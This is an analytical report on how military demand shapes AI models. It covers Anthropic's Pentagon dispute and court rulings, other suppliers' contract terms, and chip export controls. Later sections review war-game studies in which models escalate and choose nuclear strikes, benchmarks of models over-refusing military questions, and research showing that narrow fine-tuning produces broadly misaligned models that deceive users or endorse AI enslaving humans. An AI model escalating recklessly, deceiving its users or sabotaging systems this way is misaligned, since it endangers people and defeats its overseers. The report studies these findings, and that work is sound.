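In training from feedback, people or another model score several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the trained model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If intelligence analysts score refusals low, the model will refuse less. Anthropic used feedback from government customers to build Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security work, and announced in June 2025 that the model refused less often when handling classified material. The company has published little about the training, so the change could have come from scored answers, new training examples or both.

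Testing gives the buyer another chance to send feedback. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before using it in operations, by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its responses with people's. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's requests. A developer that wants its next model approved therefore has a reason to train it to do well on the tests.

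Instructions and usage policies take effect after training. An instruction placed before every conversation, such as "You are helping army logistics staff," directly changes the model's answers. A usage policy binds the customer and may not affect the model. Anthropic used this kind of policy to limit the Pentagon's use of Claude, but it had no technical means of enforcing the limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model.

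A buyer that can choose among several models doesn't need to change any of them. If one model refuses 10% of an army's requests and another refuses 1%, the army can buy the second, and developers who want the next contract will notice. The best-known case of such selection is the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic, though the Pentagon objected to the company's terms, and there is little sign that it objected to Claude's answers. Anthropic told a court that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

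The government's lawyers repeatedly cited one example of troublesome refusals, which came from a civilian agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

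### Companies had already loosened their rules

Developers accepted most military uses well before the Pentagon demanded that they accept all of them. After protests over Project Maven, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November.

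Anthropic moved in the same direction. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, all with fewer restrictions than commercial customers faced.

Commercial interest probably explains much of this. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer. He argues that slow and rigid purchasing rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. His research ended before the boom in language models had gone far, but his findings are consistent with what the large developers did next.

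### The dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and Claude Gov in March 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms already ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon didn't treat either limit as a security risk.

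In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", his AI strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

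Relations worsened after the US operation on 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that this made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used its tools.

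Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without limits.

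Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to switch. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

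### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges to designations under each law go to different courts, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The narrower law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The broader one, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work.

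Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled on the narrower law on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. A Claude model doesn't change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or read the prompts. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to understand.

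That left only the claim that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin didn't believe officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, which would have meant treating Claude as essential. In April the government began discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model for finding software weaknesses, and the National Security Agency reportedly started using it. Lin struck down the designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

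The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under the 2018 law, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military purchases during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

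This court upheld the designation by two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, because its definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company might have no remote switch. But it uses training to shape how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes his warning that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

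The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, concluding that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Anthropic remains barred from the Pentagon's supply chain but can sell its models to civilian agencies.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not limits that a supplier openly states, because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

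The evidence seems to support Lin's view that nobody seriously expected sabotage. The majority's argument can still hold, however, because an army may reasonably worry about relying on a supplier that opposes some of its plans, even if the supplier is honest.

The majority's argument could also reach much further than this dispute. Anthropic's two limits were terms in a contract, but the court counted training as a way of manipulating a product. If a developer trained its model to refuse certain military tasks, the Pentagon could call those refusals a security risk, however openly the developer described them. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. (CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court.)

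On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the president's side.

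### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Elected officials answer to voters for how the country fights, and Congress and the courts decide what is legal. Amodei was not elected, and a company that can forbid lawful uses takes over part of a decision that belongs to the public. If suppliers are allowed to do this, one with much worse judgement could also impose its views.

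Another argument is practical. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions, but even this one could dangerously delay officers facing a missile attack. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

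Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's understanding of its models, and that he wasn't second-guessing military operations. Anthropic judged that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. Its position is similar to that of an aircraft maker that refuses to certify a plane for flying in storms.

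Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers didn't foresee, such as profiling Americans from data that agencies can lawfully buy. A promise to obey the law offers little protection against surveillance that the law doesn't yet forbid. It offers even less on autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon wrote its main restrictions itself and can change them without Congress. Those restrictions are in a directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

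These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A government's right to decide how it fights doesn't give it a right to every company's product, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different one. The Pentagon's complaint is strongest when it has only one supplier, because that supplier's limits then apply to the whole military. Michael has said it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. Once several companies can do the work, one company's refusal does the armed forces little harm, and there seems to be little reason for them to do more than buy elsewhere.

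### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The wording it published allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause prohibiting deliberate use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps its safety filters in place.

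xAI agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems in February, according to press reports. The Information reported in April that Google had accepted "any lawful government purpose". The reported contract describes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight as uses for which the system isn't intended. It also denies Google any veto over lawful operations, and obliges the company to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

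| Company | General rule | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Pentagon rejected these terms) | Most lawful uses | Banned for lethal autonomous warfare | Mass surveillance banned |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Banned where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Deliberate domestic surveillance banned |
| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | "Not intended" without appropriate human oversight | "Not intended" without appropriate human oversight |
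| xAI (as reported) | All lawful uses | No published exception | No published exception |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is looser than Anthropic's because it changes whenever the Pentagon's policy does. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater." But he was writing as an angry competitor, and OpenAI's arrangement may be stricter in one respect, because its filters can block a request and Anthropic's contract terms couldn't. OpenAI has not published details of what the filters block, so it is unclear how much they restrain the Pentagon.

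If those filters can block requests, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI a risk close to the one it described in court, that a model might refuse in the middle of an operation. This suggests that the Pentagon cared less about the technical risk than about who makes the final decision.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The court's docket also lists supporting briefs from former armed-forces secretaries, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. It lists only one brief supporting the Pentagon, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Unlike the 2018 protests at Google, the employees' brief doesn't seem to have changed what either company sells to the military.

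### The switch to other models

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff in early March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven targeting system had switched months earlier.

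The world's largest military took about half a year to replace a model built into its intelligence and targeting systems. That is slow for a department at war with Iran, but quick compared with replacing an aircraft or a radar. A supplier's limits can therefore delay a determined military buyer for months if another supplier offers a model of similar quality.

Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, though he had an obvious interest in calling the change a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That comparison is mostly about the software around the models, since the official complained that GenAI.mil couldn't connect to other programs or an email inbox.

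### How government versions differ

Claude Gov is still the best-described military version of a frontier model. Commercial Claude has three kinds of protection: training that makes it follow human values and intentions, monitoring that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitor scores each prompt for risk but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is also looser.

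Training differs as well. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, it said the models refused less often and better understood intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages important to national security. Anthropic's published constitution describes the values the company wants Claude to have, but it covers only models for general use, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

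Less is known about how the other government models behave. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as a "familiar commercial experience" tailored to its staff. Vincent lists its main features as chat, files, projects and customised assistants, which ordinary ChatGPT users also have. The security clearance for GenAI.mil concerns data protection, so we can infer little from it about what the platform's models will or won't do. These models may be almost the same as the public ones, but run in a more secure setting.

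The differences could grow if the Pentagon trains models on classified data in its own data centres, as it hopes to. A model trained on years of intelligence reports and military orders might differ from a public one in its habits and priorities as well as its knowledge, and outsiders would have few ways to check whether it did.

Grogan argues that governments will prefer open models, whose parameters are freely downloadable, because no company can withdraw them or change the terms. But Anthropic couldn't switch off an installed copy of Claude Gov either. Open models have a larger advantage when an army wants to retrain its model or needs to replace it, because the army can do both without the original developer's consent. The drawback is that open models lag some months behind the best closed ones.

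### Influence beyond the contract

By May 2026 the Pentagon agreement was worth well under 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, so losing the contract alone would hardly have mattered. But the government, unlike an ordinary customer, can order other customers to leave. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, so the government could threaten it with a loss many times the value of the contract.

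Hegseth's first announcement threatened Anthropic's access to chips as well as its sales. Read literally, the ban on "any commercial activity" would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all work for the Pentagon, from renting chips to Anthropic. The formal designation was much narrower, and Lin later blocked the broader order. If that order had taken full effect, a state that uses about 2% of the world's AI compute could have cut off a leading developer from most of the compute it relied on.

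Even this threat didn't make Anthropic change its terms, though the Pentagon could exclude the company from military work. It is harder to judge how much the threat influenced the others. xAI's agreement was reported before the designation, and all three companies had other reasons to want the business. Still, any supplier negotiating after February knew what might happen if it refused.

The effect on public models appears small so far. A military customer brings in perhaps 1% of a developer's revenue, so the developer would gain little by changing a model that hundreds of millions of civilians use. It can instead fine-tune a separate government version, which costs far less than training a new model. The September ruling makes separate versions more likely, because a developer that wants military contracts now has a legal reason to keep its own limits out of the version it sells to the Pentagon.

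## Experiments on models given military aims

No public experiment seems to have tested whether training a model for military work changes how it behaves in other settings, so the available evidence is indirect. In simulated crises, ordinary models readily threaten force, and changing the scenario can make a restrained model much more aggressive. Training models on some narrow harmful tasks makes them misbehave in many other situations, but what armed forces are known to ask for looks more like the kinds of training that didn't have this effect.

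### War games

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, let language models govern eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. One model played all eight nations in each game and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each of five models in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

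All five models built up their armed forces and escalated at first. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, and nuclear strikes made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without post-training, justified one nuclear strike with "We have it! Let's use it," and such strikes made up about 7% of its actions.

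The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 matters most for the goals of AI, because both played the same game and differed mainly in their training. A military buyer might change a model's behaviour far more by undoing its post-training than by giving it a military role. But models without post-training follow instructions badly, so some of GPT-4-Base's strikes may have been close to random.

Rivera and colleagues suggest that models escalate partly because the international relations research they were trained on is mostly about how crises get worse. If so, a model trained further on war plans might escalate more readily, though they left this idea for later experiments to test.

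Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with people in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The teams advised the president in two rounds, with 21 possible actions in all. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams, in 80 games for each set-up.

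GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 did so for only ten and GPT-4o for nine. These counts include every action for which the researchers detected no difference, and with just 48 human teams they could have missed fairly large ones. The models were more warlike than the experts only in some respects. They were more likely to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let a new AI weapon pick targets.

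GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added to the briefing that the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. So a model given a military aim may not pursue it the way its commander intends.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

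GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that feedback training gave it a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways, which may explain part of the change. Even so, someone who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

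Under the rules of Payne's game, however, a model that plays to win should escalate. Each turn, territory passes to the side that chose the more escalatory action, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. One of the two leaders has a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and some scenarios include a warning that an opportunity may not come again. To represent accidents, the simulation also replaced some choices with more extreme ones, which caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

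Payne's results show that these models have no firm rule against using nuclear weapons in a game, but they are much weaker evidence of what the models would advise a real government to do. No humans played, so we can't tell whether people would have played less aggressively.

### Advice on foreign policy

Benchmarks usually ask for one decision at a time, so researchers can put thousands of similar questions to a model. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 66,473 questions, made by filling in different countries in 400 scenarios. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the most restrained.

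The answers also depended on which country the models were advising. When the only options were to use force or not, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. Adding a middle option changed the results substantially, and Gemini 1.5 Pro then mostly chose to threaten force instead of using it.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in as many as 2% of its answers to these scenarios, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at up to 22% of a model's answers.

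The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

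The models often gave a different answer when asked the same question again, which an officer who asked only once could not notice. Answers were the same in all five attempts on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts but not in others.

The gap between nuclear use in under 2% of answers and in 95% of Payne's games arises partly because one figure counts single answers and the other counts whole games. Each game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, it would occur in about 47% of games, and a 9% chance would be enough to produce 95%. The rules that reward escalation probably explain much of the remaining difference.

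CSIS and Scale AI produced both benchmarks. Scale AI also made Defense Llama, the fine-tuned military model, and would benefit if armed forces followed the 2025 recommendation to test and fine-tune models for their own purposes. The recommendation could still be right, and the models' unstable answers are a good reason to test them more.

### From simulation to real use

Armed forces mostly use language models to assist their staff, so experiments in which a model runs a fictional country by itself test a different use. Fixed lists of options also exclude many answers that models might otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues allowed models to reject every option in a sample of the nuclear scenarios, the models did so in 19% of escalation answers, usually suggesting a combination of options or attaching conditions.

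A military system also adds its own instructions, documents and software to a model, any of which could change its advice. Developers replace models so often that most published results describe versions that armed forces will soon stop using, if they ever used them.

War games are therefore better for finding out what a model might do than for estimating how often it would do it. The finding most likely to carry over to real use is that a model's choices depend on how people describe the situation and the options, because it appeared in several very different experiments. Only Payne's games tested deadlines, but real crises often have them, and the officers writing the prompts would be frightened and in a hurry.

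### Refusing military questions

A model can also fail a military user by refusing to answer. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a model might consider unsafe, and put them to 31 public models and three military ones. The results varied enormously:

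| Model | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 45% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 97% | 3% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military version of gpt-oss-20b) | 97% | 3% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 98% | 2% |

In the remaining cases, the model avoided the question, returned nothing or lacked the information. Reasoning before answering seems to make some models more cautious. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42% of the questions when it responded without reasoning and 83% when it reasoned first.

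These rates don't measure how often models refuse soldiers in practice, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. If 1% of a soldier's questions were like these, GPT-5.2's refusals of them would amount to about 1% of everything the soldier asked. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions based on military doctrine, and none refused more than 1.7% of them. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if people think ordinary ones are unusable.

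They also measured only one side of a trade-off. A soldier and a terrorist could ask the same question about explosives, and a model usually can't check who is asking. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark for national security and public safety, therefore gives each model two scores. One is the share of harmless questions that it refuses:

over-refusal = harmless questions refused ÷ all harmless questions

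The other score measures how much harmful content the model's answers contain, giving more weight to more serious kinds. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for harm but the worst possible score for over-refusal, so we would need both to judge a military model fairly.

FitzGerald and colleagues want military models that never refuse. The case for this is clear when a soldier needs to recognise a bomb. *ARMOR 2025* reports that the few refusals it found tended to involve serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat detainees. A refusal on these matters could lead to deaths, but a soldier might also want help with something illegal, and a model that never refused would remove one obstacle to that.

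The two nearly identical rows in the table come closest to a public test of military fine-tuning. Training gpt-oss-20b for military work barely changed how often it refused military questions, so a military fine-tune doesn't automatically remove a model's existing restrictions. However, the comparison covers only one small model and doesn't measure how the training affected its behaviour outside military work.

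### When narrow training spreads

Training a model for one purpose can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave alarming answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans and suggesting that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer.

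The team calls this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models. Other researchers have produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%.

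Betley and colleagues conclude from three comparisons that the intention the training examples imply matters more than their content. Training on secure code didn't make models misbehave in general, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests complied with those requests but didn't start to misbehave in general.

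The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning makes one of them more prominent. As *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes this view, an assistant that secretly inserts flaws is probably malicious or sarcastic in general, so fine-tuning a model to insert them strengthens that whole character.

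Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found support for this inside four freely downloadable models. The harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal patterns linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. By adjusting a single pattern, the researchers could make a normal model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers, or return a misbehaving one almost to normal. They traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination.

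This account is probably incomplete. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, whereas training on incorrect advice produces models that recommend harmful things. It describes why narrow training has such broad effects as a question that is still open.

The effect isn't universal, either. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, insecure code caused misalignment only in the versions specialised for programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the narrow task before they start to misbehave, so a developer can often avoid this by stopping training early. With GPT-4o, training in much smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the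 task. Experiments with a Qwen model led Betley and colleagues to doubt that stopping early would work.

Better initial training doesn't seem to protect models much against harmful fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose original training included extra text about well-behaved AI behaved better at first, but harmful fine-tuning misaligned them too.

### What this implies for military training

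*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* warns that a defence ministry could fine-tune a model to refuse less and end up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. Betley's comparison counts against this particular example, since models trained not to refuse didn't become broadly misaligned. Other kinds of military training look riskier. The table matches some possible training tasks with the nearest case that researchers have tested, and the matching is a judgement:

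| Military training task | Nearest tested case | Broad misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about air strikes | Training not to refuse | None comparable |
| Write attack software for a user who asks for it | Insecure code that the user requested | None comparable |
| Mislead the person the model is talking to | Bad medical advice | Up to 40% |
| Give an enemy software with hidden flaws | Insecure code with the flaws hidden | 20% to 50% |

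Most of what armed forces have publicly asked for falls in the first two rows. Covert propaganda and sabotage would fall in the others, and intelligence agencies are the most likely to want them. Even for those uses, the training examples could make clear that the model is helping its own side deceive an enemy. Nobody has published a test of whether that context would prevent the effect, as an innocent purpose did when models were trained on insecure code.

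A well-controlled experiment would start with identical copies of one capable model. Researchers would train one copy on open military work, such as planning and intelligence analysis, and another on deceiving an enemy. A third would get the same amount of civilian training in the same format, perhaps on planning for floods and fires. Without this third copy, researchers couldn't tell whether a change came from the military content or from fine-tuning in general. They should also repeat each training run several times, because results can vary by chance.

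They would then test all the copies on things unrelated to war, such as medical questions, office tasks and chances to deceive a user or resist being switched off. They should compare each copy with the original model and distinguish bad intentions from lost ability. Existing safety tests fail to make that distinction, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 1% to 2%, the researchers would need about 2,300 answers from each group, or more if the answers within a training run resemble each other.

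These experiments would not be expensive. Betley's team needed only 6,000 training examples, and a university could write as many from published military manuals. The training that armed forces really use would be harder to test, because much of it is secret. Only the developers and their government customers could test it, and they may already have done so without publishing the results.

Even a clear effect in a military model wouldn't show that military demand changes the AI everyone else uses. The effect would spread to public models only if developers trained them the same way or built them from the military ones, and so far developers seem mostly to keep the military versions separate.

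## How security policy steers chips, money and releases

National security policy affects the AI that civilians use mainly through rules about who may buy chips and who may use new models. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide. The public one returned 19 days later with stricter filters. The government needed no AI compute of its own to bring about these changes. Emergency powers, federal land and international agreements have had much less effect so far.

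### Chips for China

Since October 2022, US export controls have required companies to get a licence before selling advanced AI chips to China. Officials feared that the chips would help the Chinese armed forces design weapons and help the security services watch the population. The controls also cover civilian buyers, so even a company that makes shopping assistants loses access to the chips.

Since 2023 the main test has been a chip's total processing performance:

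total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, scores only 2,368. But it moves data in and out of memory faster than an H100, which makes it good for running trained models. The control therefore did more to slow the training of new models than to stop the Chinese army, or anyone else, from running existing ones.

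Commercial interests have since loosened the policy. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to sales of the much faster H200 for a 25% cut, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for access to the Chinese market. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be true, but giving the US government a share of the revenue does not reduce any security risk the chips pose.

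The controls affected civilian developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. So a policy with a military purpose limited what a chatbot company could train, although the Chinese armed forces probably use only a small part of the country's AI compute.

### Why the controls cover everyone

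American officials justify such broad controls partly by China's policy of civil–military fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. The policy aims to get companies, universities and the armed forces to share research, equipment and staff. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. If any Chinese company might have to help the army, a licence based on the buyer's promise of civilian use offers little protection.

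China's policy of military-civil fusion has brought new suppliers into military work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were companies that declared no state ownership. But the notices don't show how much computing the work takes, and 338 suppliers are a tiny part of China's technology industry, so complete fusion remains an ambition. The United States also buys AI from private companies. The main difference is how easily a company can refuse, though Anthropic's experience suggests that refusing can badly hurt a company's business in the United States too.

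### Emergency powers and federal land

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, pay companies to expand production, and demand information about what they make.

Of the Defense Production Act's powers, only the power to demand information has had much effect on AI developers. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required them to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, which would take 40,000 H100s a little over three months at 30% of their 16-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before a planned rule requiring regular reports took effect. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic but never did, and it is doubtful that it would have let him obtain Claude without limits on its use. The military can plausibly demand priority for an existing product,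 but making a company retrain its model is closer to ordering a new one.

Federal land and faster permits help companies build data centres sooner. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand. The Department of Energy chose four of its sites for development, and the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases that October. A 100-megawatt site could hold roughly 95,000 H100-equivalents. Companies would still have to find the money, chips and customers, so the policy mostly adds computing for which there is already demand. It would steer AI more if the leases required companies to give the military access.

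### The order of 2 June

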